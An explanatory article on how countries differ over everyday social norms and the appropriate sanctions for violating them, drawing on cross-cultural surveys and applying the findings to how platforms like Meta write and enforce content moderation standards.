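# Cultural variation in social norms and cross-border content moderation standards

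## Social norms, sanctions and the parts of a moderation standard

*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) defines content moderation as the approval, filtering or removal of online posts according to a platform's rules or a community's norms. Users do some of it themselves, for instance by blocking accounts. On the largest services, the operating company also moderates, using software and paid reviewers. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, applies one set of written rules, its Community Standards, to users across much of the world. Those users disagree about which behaviour is wrong, how wrong it is and how to respond to it. Whether a company should write different rules for different countries depends partly on the nature of these disagreements, some of which psychologists have measured.

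### Norms and the responses to breaking them

A social norm is a rule, shared within a group and usually unwritten, about what behaviour its members approve or disapprove of. For example, a man who listens to music on headphones during a funeral breaks a social norm. No law or chapel sign forbids it, but the other mourners think it wrong, and he could have known that they would. Cislaghi and Heise (2018) give nearly the same definition in *Theory and practice of social norms interventions*, and warn that usage varies between disciplines, with some scholars including mere etiquette and others the most serious moral duties.

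A law has a written text and a date, but nobody drafted social norms such as the rule about headphones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares norms to a grammar, which also defines what is acceptable in a group without anyone having designed it. A norm is therefore harder to change deliberately than a statute, which a legislature can amend or repeal.

Norms also differ from private attitudes. Cislaghi and Heise give the example of a person who dislikes going to church but goes because the people around them go and expect them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm only if they believe that others both follow it and think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm on this account, because most people would do it regardless of what others did.

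Because a norm depends on expectations, it can survive when hardly anyone privately believes in it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The mourners could likewise all be indifferent to the headphones while each is sure that the rest are scandalised. A survey question such as "is this behaviour justified?" measures attitudes, and Cislaghi and Heise point out that most large international surveys, including the World Values Survey, contain no specific measure of norms. Researchers then use the average attitude as a stand-in for the norm, which works badly wherever people misjudge what their neighbours think.

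One mourner might tell the man to take the headphones off, another might say nothing to him but complain to a cousin afterwards, and a third might avoid him from then on. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) call these responses verbal confrontation, gossip and social ostracism. They treat all three as sanctions, meaning responses that express disapproval of a norm violation, even if the person responding does not intend to change the violator's behaviour. The mourners could also do nothing, which some groups may prefer.

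Sanctions are subject to their own norms, called metanorms, which specify the appropriate sanction for a violation. If a mourner in a chapel slapped a man for violating a norm instead of hissing at him, the other mourners would probably condemn her.

The last term, domain, means a kind of norm violation. Wearing headphones at a funeral and singing in a library both belong to the domain of out-of-place behaviour. Taking too much from a shared well belongs to another domain, the overuse of common resources. A metanorm is domain-independent when the differences between countries stay about the same across domains. For example, people in one country might be more willing than people in another to scold someone for wearing headphones at a funeral. If the metanorm is domain-independent, they are also more willing, by about as much, to scold someone for taking too much from the well.

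### Moderation as a sanction

Removing a post fits the definition of a sanction because it responds to a violation in a way that expresses disapproval. Warnings, suspensions and bans, which *Beyond Likes* (2025) also lists as ways platforms enforce norms, fit the definition too. Researchers call removing posts or suspending accounts hard moderation, and labelling posts or reducing their reach soft moderation.

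Some of these have rough counterparts at the funeral. A warning resembles confrontation, since the user learns what the objection is, and a ban resembles ostracism. A label is somewhat like gossip, since third parties learn what the platform thinks of a post. Reduced reach is harder to place, because the author may never notice it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that a main reason for preferring one sanction to another is whether the target becomes aware of it, so affected users may care a good deal whether a post is removed or silently loses its audience.

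The most obvious limit of the analogy is what the punisher risks. A mourner who confronts the man exposes herself to dislike or avoidance, while gossip and exclusion carry less danger of retaliation, according to the literature that *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reviews. A company that deletes one person's post faces no comparable risk from that person, though harsh enforcement can drive many users to less moderated services. The mourner also belongs to the group whose norm she is defending. She can see the man's face and may know that he is listening to the dead woman's favourite song. A platform's reviewer is a stranger to everyone involved and is applying a document. The people who wrote it can revise it whenever they choose, which makes it more like a law than a norm, although no legislature enacts it.

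According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), hundreds of billions of pieces of content were produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and the company removed less than 0.1% of them by mistake. At just under that limit, there could be nearly a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts. Because the percentage is a share of all content, most of which no one would consider removing, it doesn't show how often a removal is wrong.

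These differences affect how far research about mourners and neighbours applies to companies. Someone might think it rude for another funeral guest to shout at the man with the headphones but proper for the undertaker to ask him to leave. Studies of metanorms mostly examine responses like the guest's. A platform's role is more like the undertaker's, so what people want from platforms needs to be studied separately.

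### One post on its way through

Suppose one of the mourners films the man and posts the clip on Facebook with an insulting caption. The post is itself a sanction, gossip with a very large audience. Whoever moderates it has to decide whether that sanction went too far, which is a question about metanorms.

The path begins with the written rule, for example one that forbids posts that degrade private individuals. The people who drafted it had to decide whether mocking a person's conduct counts as degrading them (the definition of a violation), how bad such a post is compared with a threat or a scam (its severity), and what the platform should do about it (the response). These three decisions make up the moderation standard in the narrow sense. Judgements about norms can obviously enter into each of them, and can also enter at several less obvious points later.

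Software can apply the rule only after people have turned it into examples. Annotators label sample posts as violating or not, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts new posts. Meta also uses each decision by its working reviewers as training data. An annotator who thinks public shaming is a fair return for disrespect to the dead will label the funeral clip differently from one who thinks it cruel, and both may sincerely believe they are applying the rule as written.

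Labels also affect what a company believes about its own platform. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimate. If so, the estimate could have risen without users posting more nudity.

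The trained classifier gives the funeral clip a score, in effect an estimate of how likely it is to break the rule. People at the company choose the cut-off scores that determine what happens next. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system in which software might remove a post when a violation was nearly certain and would pass less certain cases to people. Choosing a cut-off means deciding whether it is worse to leave a cruel clip up or to take a harmless one down. Societies could reasonably differ on that even if they agreed about every individual clip.

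If the clip's score is uncertain, it goes into a queue for human review. Meta orders its queue by severity, by how fast people are sharing the post and by how likely the post is to violate the rules. A mild insult with forty views may therefore wait a long time behind a viral threat. Ranking by severity involves a judgement about which harms matter most, and reviewers may not reach low-ranked posts in time to make a difference. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes how automation also routes posts to reviewers with suitable language skills and subject knowledge. The reviewers' screens highlight slurs according to the region where the review takes place, which is one of the few points at which Meta builds local usage directly into the tools.

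The reviewer, or increasingly a model, then leaves the clip alone, labels it, limits its reach, removes it or suspends the account. If the clip complies with the Community Standards but breaks a law in the country where the funeral took place, the platform may impose a geographic restriction, which hides the clip from viewers in that country and leaves it visible elsewhere.

Finally, the person who posted the clip can appeal. An appeal usually tests whether the platform applied the rule correctly, so an objection to the rule itself needs another route. At Meta, one such route is the Oversight Board, an outside body that decides selected cases and recommends policy changes. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. For 80% of them, by its own count, it had committed either to carrying them out or to exploring whether it could.

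Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would do a growing share of enforcement over the next few years. The Community Standards would stay the same, and people would keep a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by the summer, and that the company aimed to reach nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year.

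*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites a company spokesperson who said that the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10% more violations. Meta employees, however, told The Guardian that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both accounts could be accurate, because average performance across all languages can improve while performance in some languages gets worse.

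The 13% figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the model. If the figure rests on that comparison, it measures agreement with those reviewers' reading of the rules. A model could do very well by that measure and still make a decision about the funeral clip that most people at the funeral would find absurd.

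### Three meanings of "consistent within a country"

Asking what a country's norm is makes sense mainly if norms vary less within countries than between them. Researchers often report that they do, and describe norms or metanorms as "consistent within a country". The phrase can mean three things. Subgroups may have similar averages, so that students, for example, rate a response about as appropriate as non-students do. Individuals may agree with one another. Or the country's pattern may hold across kinds of violation, so that a country more favourable than its neighbours to scolding at funerals is also more favourable to scolding at the well.

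Any of these can be true without the others. In the invented ratings below, two students and two non-students in each of four countries rate how appropriate it is to scold the violator, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate).

| Country | Funeral: students | Funeral: non-students | Funeral: average | Well: students | Well: non-students | Well: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
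| A | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3 |
| B | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| D | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 3 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 3 |

In country A, students and non-students have the same average, and the country's average is one point higher than B's for both violations. Yet half of A's people think scolding is nearly always inappropriate, while the other half think it is exactly right. People in country C agree completely about each violation, but C is the least favourable of the four countries to scolding at the funeral and the most favourable at the well, so its answer for one violation would be a misleading guide to the other. Country D has the same averages as A and is just as consistent across the two violations, but its disagreement is between students and non-students, who are four points apart.

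If a platform chose its response for country A by the national average, it would arrive at a 3, which nobody in A gave. The average is equally unrepresentative in D, but the platform could at least identify two groups there, each with a settled view. B is the only country where a single national setting would suit everyone in both cases.

The distinction matters for interpreting the 57-country survey. Eriksson and colleagues found that subgroups within a country tended to have similar metanorms and that differences between countries were largely stable across kinds of violation. Neither finding shows how much two people from the same country would agree, since both would hold in Country A.

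## How much countries differ over what counts as a violation

Psychologists have asked people in dozens of countries how appropriate ordinary acts are in ordinary places, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral, kissing on a bus or arguing in a library. The answers cover well over a hundred such combinations and give a fairly detailed picture of how much countries disagree about what counts as a violation.

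### Tight and loose cultures

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. The paper defines a tight culture as one with many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and a loose culture as one with weak norms and more tolerance.

In one part of the questionnaire, participants rated six statements about their country as a whole from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One statement was that others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. People in some countries are more likely than people elsewhere to agree with a statement or pick an extreme answer, whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer across the whole questionnaire from that person's ratings. They then averaged the results by country and multiplied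 them by ten.

Ukraine was the loosest, at 1.6, and Pakistan the tightest, at 12.3. The United States scored 5.1, Norway 9.5 and India 11.0. The multiplication makes the spread look bigger, because Ukraine and Pakistan were about one step out of six apart on the original scale.

In another part of the study, participants rated the appropriateness of 12 behaviours in each of 15 situations. A country scored higher on constraint when its people found fewer of these 180 combinations appropriate. Constraint scores correlated with tightness scores at 0.55, where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match, so how strict people think their country is only roughly predicts how much they themselves disapprove of. Nationality accounted for 13% of the variance in the tightness answers and 31% in constraint. The rest was variation among people in the same country.

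Gelfand and colleagues think that groups under threat need more coordination and so punish deviance more. With national income held constant, tightness correlated with population density in the year 1500 (0.77), natural disasters (0.47) and territorial threats from neighbours during the twentieth century (0.41). Correlations across some thirty countries can't establish that threats cause tightness, and the researchers expect influence to run in both directions.

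Tight nations also had less open media and more laws and political pressure controlling them. Autocratic rule correlated with tightness too, at 0.47, so a platform that encounters a strict speech law in a tight country cannot tell from the law alone whether it reflects what people there disapprove of or what their government wants to suppress.

Another weakness of a tightness score is that a single number can't show what a country is strict about, which someone drafting a rule needs to know. In the World Values Survey, people in tighter nations were less willing to call a list of acts justifiable, including taking bribes, dodging fares, divorce and homosexuality (a correlation of −0.48). Two countries could have the same average on such a list while one condemned bribery and the other condemned divorce.

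### Reasons for disapproving

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues returned to Gelfand's behaviours and asked people what they thought was wrong with them. Eriksson and Strimling also led the 57-country survey of metanorms. The new study surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. It kept Gelfand's 12 behaviours, added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone, and paired all 15 with ten situations. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", and the researchers treated a society's average rating as its norm. They had set their hypotheses and a deadline in advance, and their main results come from the 17,288 people in 71 societies who responded in time. Including the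 late responses changed the results little.

Some participants also had to pick the main objection a disapproving person would have to the behaviour. They could call it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, say that nobody would disapprove, or choose "other". People saw kissing in a job interview as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as lacking in sense.

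To find out whether these reasons varied with culture, the researchers split the societies in half by what they call individualistic morality. The idea comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account in which moral judgements draw on a small set of intuitive concerns. A society's morality is individualistic to the extent that people there prioritise care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, over loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together. Participants answered nine dilemmas that set one kind of concern against the other, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

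The two halves gave very similar reasons. Across the 150 combinations, their answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

The comparison is coarse. Only about 326 people worldwide gave a reason for any given combination, too few to compare individual countries, and a single country with unusual reasons would not stand out within its half of the comparison. Respondents also had few reasons to choose from. A mourner who objects to the headphones because they insult the dead, or because the eldest son is speaking, has to choose between "inconsiderate" and "other". Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that concerns such as authority and loyalty are missing and would matter in settings with a hierarchy or rival groups.

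The societies also ranked the behaviours in much the same order. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' account for general readers, reports that behaviour people judged inappropriate in rural Bangladesh was typically inappropriate in urban Australia too. Ratings of different behaviours within one society varied much more than ratings of one behaviour across societies. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) calls the similarities "much greater than the differences".

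That conclusion depends partly on which behaviours and situations were rated. Pairing every behaviour with every situation produces some combinations that hardly anyone minds, such as talking in a park, and others that hardly anyone accepts, such as shouting in anger at a funeral. With a range that wide, almost any set of countries will look alike. If the researchers had asked only about borderline cases, which are mostly what people argue about in a platform's rules, the ratings would have varied less from one behaviour to the next, and differences between countries would have made up a larger share of the total variation.

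### The same reasons with different weights

If people everywhere object for the same reasons, countries could still differ in how much each reason counts. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor adds to a rating when the other factors stay the same. They first recoded the scale to run from −2.5 to 2.5. With all the terms that involve a society's morality score collected in one place, the formula is:

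$$A = \beta_0 + M\,(\beta_1 + \beta_2 I_b + \beta_3 V_b + \beta_4 I_{xb} + \beta_5 L_{xb}) + \text{other terms}$$

*A* is one person's rating of behaviour *b* in situation *x*, and *M* is the individualistic morality score of that person's society. *I* with the subscript *b* is how inconsiderate people find the behaviour in general, and *V* is how vulgar they find it in general. *I* and *L* with the subscript *xb* measure how much more inconsiderate (*I*) or senseless (*L*) the behaviour seems in this situation than it usually does. The other terms cover the direct effect of each concern, the person's own moral priorities, age and gender, and baseline differences between behaviours, societies and individuals.

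Everything inside the brackets acts as one slope. It gives the number of points by which a rating rises for each extra point of individualistic morality. With the estimates filled in, the slope is:

$$0.28 - 0.09\,I_b + 0.04\,V_b - 0.10\,I_{xb} - 0.07\,L_{xb}$$

The 0.28 means that more individualistic societies are more permissive in general, which the researchers attribute to the value those societies place on liberty. The morality score alone accounted for 57% of the variance in overall permissiveness across the 71 societies. The main results held when the researchers controlled for national income and for the tendency of neighbouring countries and countries with related languages to resemble one another.

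The more an act bothers other people, the less extra tolerance individualistic societies show for it. If the act is inconsiderate enough, they are stricter than less individualistic societies.

Lacking sense also lowers it, though perhaps for a different reason. People in individualistic societies seem more inclined to judge an uncommon act wrong, and senseless acts are uncommon. When the researchers added each act's perceived commonness to the model, the effect shrank from −0.07 to −0.01.

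The concerns appear to enter the formula in standard deviations, judging by how the raw and standardised coefficients compare, so 0 stands for an average behaviour and 2 for an extreme one. The table below applies the slope to Ethiopia and Sweden. The slopes and the two countries' morality scores come from the study, but the concern scores are invented for illustration.

| Behaviour | Assumed concerns | Slope | Ethiopia | Sweden | Sweden minus Ethiopia |
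|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing, typical situation | all average | 0.28 | −0.53 | +0.36 | +0.90 |
| Laughing in a library | inconsiderate there: 2 | 0.08 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| Shouting in anger in a library | inconsiderate in general: 1; more so there: 2 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Kissing, typical situation | vulgar: 2 | 0.36 | −0.68 | +0.47 | +1.15 |

The country columns show how much each society's morality raises or lowers an act's rating, not the rating itself. Shouting in a library would get a terrible rating in both countries, because inconsiderateness directly lowers ratings everywhere. The gap between the two countries depends on the act. It is almost a full point for ordinary laughter, much smaller for laughing in a library, and zero for shouting in one.

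Societies that are stricter about one behavior are sometimes looser about another. In one study, societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema had looser norms about laughing in the park. A single ranking of countries from tight to loose cannot represent this, because a country's position would differ between the two settings.

The vulgarity coefficient is small. For an act two standard deviations more vulgar than average, the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden in the table widens from 0.90 to 1.15. Individualistic societies tolerate vulgar behaviour more than other societies do, but mostly because they are more tolerant of nearly all behaviour.

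A one-point gap between the two most extreme societies on a six-point scale can change whether an act near the middle of the scale counts as a violation, because a rule has to sort behaviour into violations and non-violations. If Ethiopians gave an act an average of −0.4 and Swedes gave it 0.5, for example, the two societies would reach opposite verdicts. A gap of that size would not change the verdict on an act that everyone detests.

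### The Moral Flavours Model

*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a general theory, the Moral Flavours Model. A norm depends on how much moral concern a behaviour arouses overall, on the behaviour's "flavour" (the type of concern), and on the society's "tastes" (how sensitive people there are to each type). Laughing in a library has a flavour of inconsiderateness. In the regression above, Swedes react to that flavour more strongly than Ethiopians do, which offsets much of the Swedes' general permissiveness.

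The model predicted 76% of the variance in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours, such as euthanasia, in 42 societies. It predicted 88% of the variance in norms about the 150 everyday combinations in 90 societies.

The 88% is less impressive than it looks because it covers all the variation in the data, most of which is between behaviours. Someone who knew nothing about culture and guessed the world average for each act would already do well. A better test here would be how much of the remaining variation, the differences between countries, the model can predict. The 76% is ambiguous in the same way, though perhaps less so, since countries probably disagree more about euthanasia than about singing on a bus.

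The same tastes worked for both sets of behaviours, so a society's reaction to bad manners helps predict its reaction to matters of life and death. If the pattern extends to posts, a company entering a new country could learn something about how people there will judge a cruel video from how they judge noise in a library. It would still have to check, because the character of a post may be much harder to identify than that of a song on a bus.

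### Twenty years of change

Eriksson and colleagues (2025) compared Gelfand's data, now more than twenty years old, with newer ratings of the same 12 behaviours in the same ten situations across 22 societies. In 2023 and 2024, people mostly found the same things inappropriate as in the early 2000s, and overall permissiveness had risen by only 0.03 points. Gelfand had found similar stability over a longer period. Her American ratings of how much each situation constrained behaviour correlated at 0.92 with ratings that two psychologists had published in 1974.

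The acceptability of particular behaviours did shift, and in the same direction nearly everywhere. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points. Listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in 21 of them, with an average gain of 0.48 points. That figure is an average over ten situations, so it doesn't show that headphones became more acceptable at a funeral. Flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31.

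The researchers had assumed that the world's morality was becoming more individualistic, so they predicted that people would have become stricter about inconsiderate acts and more relaxed about vulgar ones. People did become stricter about inconsiderate acts, but they also became stricter about vulgar ones.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may increasingly see vulgarity as a way of harming others by offending them. Someone who doesn't mind a crude remark could then still think it wrong to make it in front of people who do. This is plausible, but the finding rests on only 12 behaviours and seems to depend largely on flirting. Kissing lost only 0.07 points, and cursing, which the researchers mention as an example of the stricter trend, gained 0.09. Perhaps people have changed their minds about flirting in particular, because they now think more about the person being flirted with.

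Moral attitudes on larger questions can also change in similar ways in different countries. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of 27 moral issues in the United States and the United Kingdom over half a century. Attitudes changed in almost the same way in both countries. Acceptance of homosexuality rose fast, acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and acceptance of the death penalty fell.

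Global media will not settle these disagreements if norms in different countries change in parallel. If all countries become stricter about flirting by about the same amount, for example, a company has to revise its definition of harassment everywhere, but the countries still differ as much as before.

### How far the findings reach

None of the samples was nationally representative. Local researchers recruited whoever they could by email, through social media or by offering course credit. In the 90-society study, at least 55% of participants were students and the average age was 27. Each society's rating of each combination came from about 54 people on average.

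The values these samples expressed did correlate with those in representative surveys, at 0.72 for attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce and at 0.81 for religious belief. Students and non-students also had similar morality scores. But a correlation shows only that the countries fall in roughly the right order, not whether the distances between them are right. Young people who answer online surveys in Lagos and Stockholm may well have more in common than their grandparents do, in which case the study understates how much the two countries differ.

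Comparing countries also requires that a question mean the same thing in each one, which psychologists call measurement invariance. The nine moral dilemmas passed a basic test of this, because the answers fitted together in a similar way across societies. They failed a stricter test because people in some societies gave higher or lower answers to particular dilemmas than their general outlook would predict, so the distance of 3.2 points between Ethiopia and Sweden is approximate. In Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the questionnaire omitted two items, about violating a religious rule and breaking with a strong tradition, and the researchers estimated the answers from other responses. The Saudi version also had no questions about kissing, and the Kuwaiti version had none about kissing or flirting. The data are therefore thinnest on some of the subjects where those countries might have differed most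 from the rest.

Poorly worded survey questions can mislead a field for a long time. For decades, surveys suggested that Americans were as collectivistic as people in China or Japan. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research with 12,000 people in 100 cultures, which traces this result to questions that mixed up warm feelings towards one's group with binding duties to it.

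The largest gap is between the behaviours in these studies and the ones platforms deal with, since no participants rated posts. A person who laughs in a library does it once, in front of people in the same room who probably share the norm. A clip of the man at the funeral can reach his relatives, strangers in the same town and viewers on another continent in one afternoon.

The situation mattered most when people judged whether an act was inconsiderate, accounting for 60% of the variation in their judgements, compared with only 9% for vulgarity. Moderation rules can therefore describe vulgar content fairly well by listing what it depicts, as rules on nudity do. Inconsiderate content is harder to define this way, because the same clip may be cruel when a stranger posts it and a family joke when the sister of the man in it does.

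People can also agree that harm is the problem but disagree about whose harm matters. Dolan's *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (2026) describes a study in which students from 41 cultural groups ranked the moral standing of people and things. They agreed on most of the order, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom. But only 21 of the groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. An insult to foreigners might therefore count as a serious violation in one country and a trivial one in another, even though people in both would condemn an insult to a neighbour for the same reason.

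### Consequences for writing the rule

If the findings carry over to posts, at least roughly, a company could write a single list of reasons for objecting to content that people in most countries would recognise, but it could not assume that they would draw the line in the same place. A rule against degrading private individuals is based on inconsiderateness, so the regression predicts fairly small differences between countries, with individualistic societies possibly stricter. A rule against nudity is based mainly on vulgarity, where the regression predicts the widest differences and the most permissive views in individualistic societies.

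A drafter in Stockholm might therefore regard the rule about degrading people as essential and the rule about nudity as fussy. A drafter in Addis Ababa could accept the reasons for both rules and still want a much stricter one on nudity. If either wrote the global standard alone, it would probably seem like common sense to that drafter because it would reflect the priorities they grew up with. The two would do better to start by listing the borderline cases, since they may find little to argue about in the clear ones.

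## How countries differ over the right response to a violation

Two mourners can agree that the man wearing headphones at a funeral behaved badly and still disagree about how to respond. One thinks somebody should speak sharply to him, while the other thinks making a scene would be worse than the headphones. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed people in 57 countries to find out whether opinions about the right response differ between countries.

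### The 57-country survey

The researchers questioned 22,863 adults in 57 countries, mostly in 2019. Seven of the countries are in Africa, ten in the Americas, 18 in Asia and 21 in Europe, and the other is Australia. The researchers aimed for about 200 students from a major city in each country, and in 31 countries they also questioned people who were not full-time students. Students made up 18,091 of the total.

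Each participant judged ten scenarios. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* describes one of them in detail, an animation about taking too much of a shared resource. In it, four coloured triangles take turns moving small circles from a common pile to their own corners, until the purple triangle grabs all the remaining circles. Four written scenarios described out-of-place behaviour: wearing headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library and reading a newspaper at the cinema.

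The remaining five described reactions that might themselves be excessive. In two, somebody uses physical force, once against the greedy triangle and once against a person who insulted a man's mother. In the other three, somebody reprimands a person who was rude in public, speaks ill of that person or stays away from them.

For each of ten scenarios, participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). They then rated four responses to it: making an angry remark to the violator, talking to someone else about the violator, avoiding the violator in future and doing nothing. Each person gave 50 ratings in total. The figures for physical confrontation come from the two scenarios in which somebody uses force, because the four responses did not include it.

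Like Gelfand, the researchers corrected for people's general answering habits. They shifted each person's ratings up or down by a constant, so that everyone's 50 ratings had the same average.

### Separating the response from the act

Suppose people in one country approve of scolding the man at the funeral more than people in another country do. They may be more comfortable with scolding in general, or they may just find headphones at a funeral more shocking. Only the former is a difference in metanorms. Eriksson and colleagues separated the two with this model, which they estimated for one response at a time:

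$$R_{s,c,i} = R_c + b_1 N_{s,c} + b_2 N_{s,c,i} + e_{c,i} + e_{s,c,i}$$

The left side is the rating that person *i* in country *c* gives to the response, say scolding, in scenario *s*. *N* is the appropriateness of the violation itself, relative to the world average. It appears twice, as the country's average opinion and as the person's own. The coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the same for all countries and show how much approval of the response changes when the act seems one point more acceptable. The two *e* terms capture the person's general leaning and whatever else the model does not explain. *R* with the subscript *c* is the country's metanorm, the rating the response would get there for an act that people found as wrong as the world does on average.

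To see why the adjustment matters, suppose people in countries E and F both rate scolding 3.0 on average, but people in E find the violations half a point less acceptable than the world average and people in F find them half a point more acceptable. If the two coefficients add up to −0.6, E's strict view of the acts accounts for 0.3 points of its approval, so its metanorm is 2.7, while F's is 3.3. People in F are readier to scold, since they approve of it as much as people in E do even though the acts bother them less.

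The adjustment assumes that approval of a sanction rises at the same rate everywhere as acts get worse. In a country where people tolerate small offences but are suddenly severe towards larger ones, a single number will fit neither kind. The measure for physical confrontation is not adjusted this way and is the average rating of the two scenarios involving force.

### Worse acts and preferred responses

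In nearly every country, people approved of sanctions more when they thought worse of the act. Across the ten scenarios, the correlation between the acceptability of the act and the acceptability of the response averaged −0.77 for verbal confrontation, −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for ostracism. For doing nothing, the correlation was positive everywhere and averaged 0.57. A platform that acts more readily against worse posts therefore follows a principle that people seem to accept almost universally, although they may disagree about which posts are worse.

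The figure for ostracism may be weaker because deciding to avoid the man in future is a judgement on him, while an angry remark is about the headphones.

Doing nothing had the highest metanorm score in 31 countries, and verbal confrontation had the highest in the other 26. Gossip was the most approved sanction in 17 of the 31, and ostracism was the most approved in Thailand. In the other 13, people who had to choose a sanction would presumably choose verbal confrontation.

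The worldwide averages were close together: 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for verbal confrontation, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for ostracism. Physical confrontation averaged 1.80, though it was measured with different scenarios. Doing nothing and verbal confrontation were rated so similarly that a small difference in opinion can change which comes first, so a map of each country's top-rated response would exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, people in more than half of these countries rated doing nothing above every sanction, whereas many social scientists had assumed that people see a bystander who fails to punish as selfish.

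### Whether the differences hold across kinds of violation

Eriksson and colleagues expected a country's metanorm to be much the same for different violations, such as emptying a common pile or singing in a library. To test this, they calculated each country's metanorm from the triangle animation alone and compared it with the main measure, which used both the animation and the four out-of-place scenarios. The two measures correlated at 0.92 for gossip, 0.79 for verbal confrontation, 0.66 for ostracism and 0.29 for doing nothing.

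These figures look stronger than they are because the main measure is an average of five scenarios, and the animation is one of them. Even if the five scenarios were unrelated and countries varied equally on each, the expected correlation between the animation and that average would be 0.45.

A rough correction is possible on the assumption that all pairs of scenarios are equally related. If *r* is the reported correlation, the correlation between one scenario and another is then:

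$$\rho = \frac{5r^2 - 1}{4}$$

| Response | Reported correlation | Rough correlation between two scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Verbal confrontation | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Ostracism | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Doing nothing | 0.29 | −0.14 |

The corrected values, though only approximate, change the interpretation. Gossip looks domain-independent by any standard. Verbal confrontation is fairly consistent across domains, and ostracism only modestly so. The 95% confidence interval for ostracism ran from 0.41 to 0.81, so the data do not quite rule out a value as low as unrelated scenarios would produce.

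The reported correlation for physical confrontation was 0.87, but the animated attack made up half of the measure it was compared with. Because of this overlap, the correlation would be 0.71 even if the two scenarios were unrelated. The same kind of correction lowers the 0.87 to about 0.51.

As further evidence, the researchers found that a measure based on all ten scenarios correlated above 0.9 with the main measure for every response, although these two measures share scenarios too. They also found that a country's ratings of a given response were generally consistent across scenarios.

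Inaction matters a good deal for moderation because platforms leave most content up. A country's tolerance for inaction in the headphones scenario seems to reveal little about its tolerance in the greed scenario. The format may partly explain this, since the greed scenario was an animation, and it was the only one of the five about cooperation and the only one without human characters. Someone who would ignore a greedy purple triangle might still object to a neighbour who drained the well.

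According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the conventions that determine what counts as a sanction usually apply more widely than those that make a particular act wrong. Someone who has learned what a cold silence means can recognise it in a library or at a funeral. But the paper also cites an anthropological anecdote in which one culture's way of showing disapproval does not have its usual effect on someone from another culture. A warning label could fail in the same way if users took it for a technical notice.

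### Gossip against the other sanctions

Before the survey, it was unclear whether some societies approve of sanctions in general more than others do. If they did, countries that favour confrontation would also favour ostracism and gossip. The table gives the correlations between countries' metanorms for each pair of sanctions, with the metanorm for doing nothing held constant.

| | Physical confrontation | Verbal confrontation | Ostracism |
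|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confrontation | 0.14 | | |
| Ostracism | 0.56 | −0.27 | |
| Gossip | −0.72 | −0.50 | −0.57 |

Countries that approve of physical confrontation tend to approve of ostracism too, but this approval is almost unrelated to their view of an angry remark. Approval of gossip tends to be lower where approval of each of the other responses is higher. A single scale from lenient to punitive would therefore misplace many countries.

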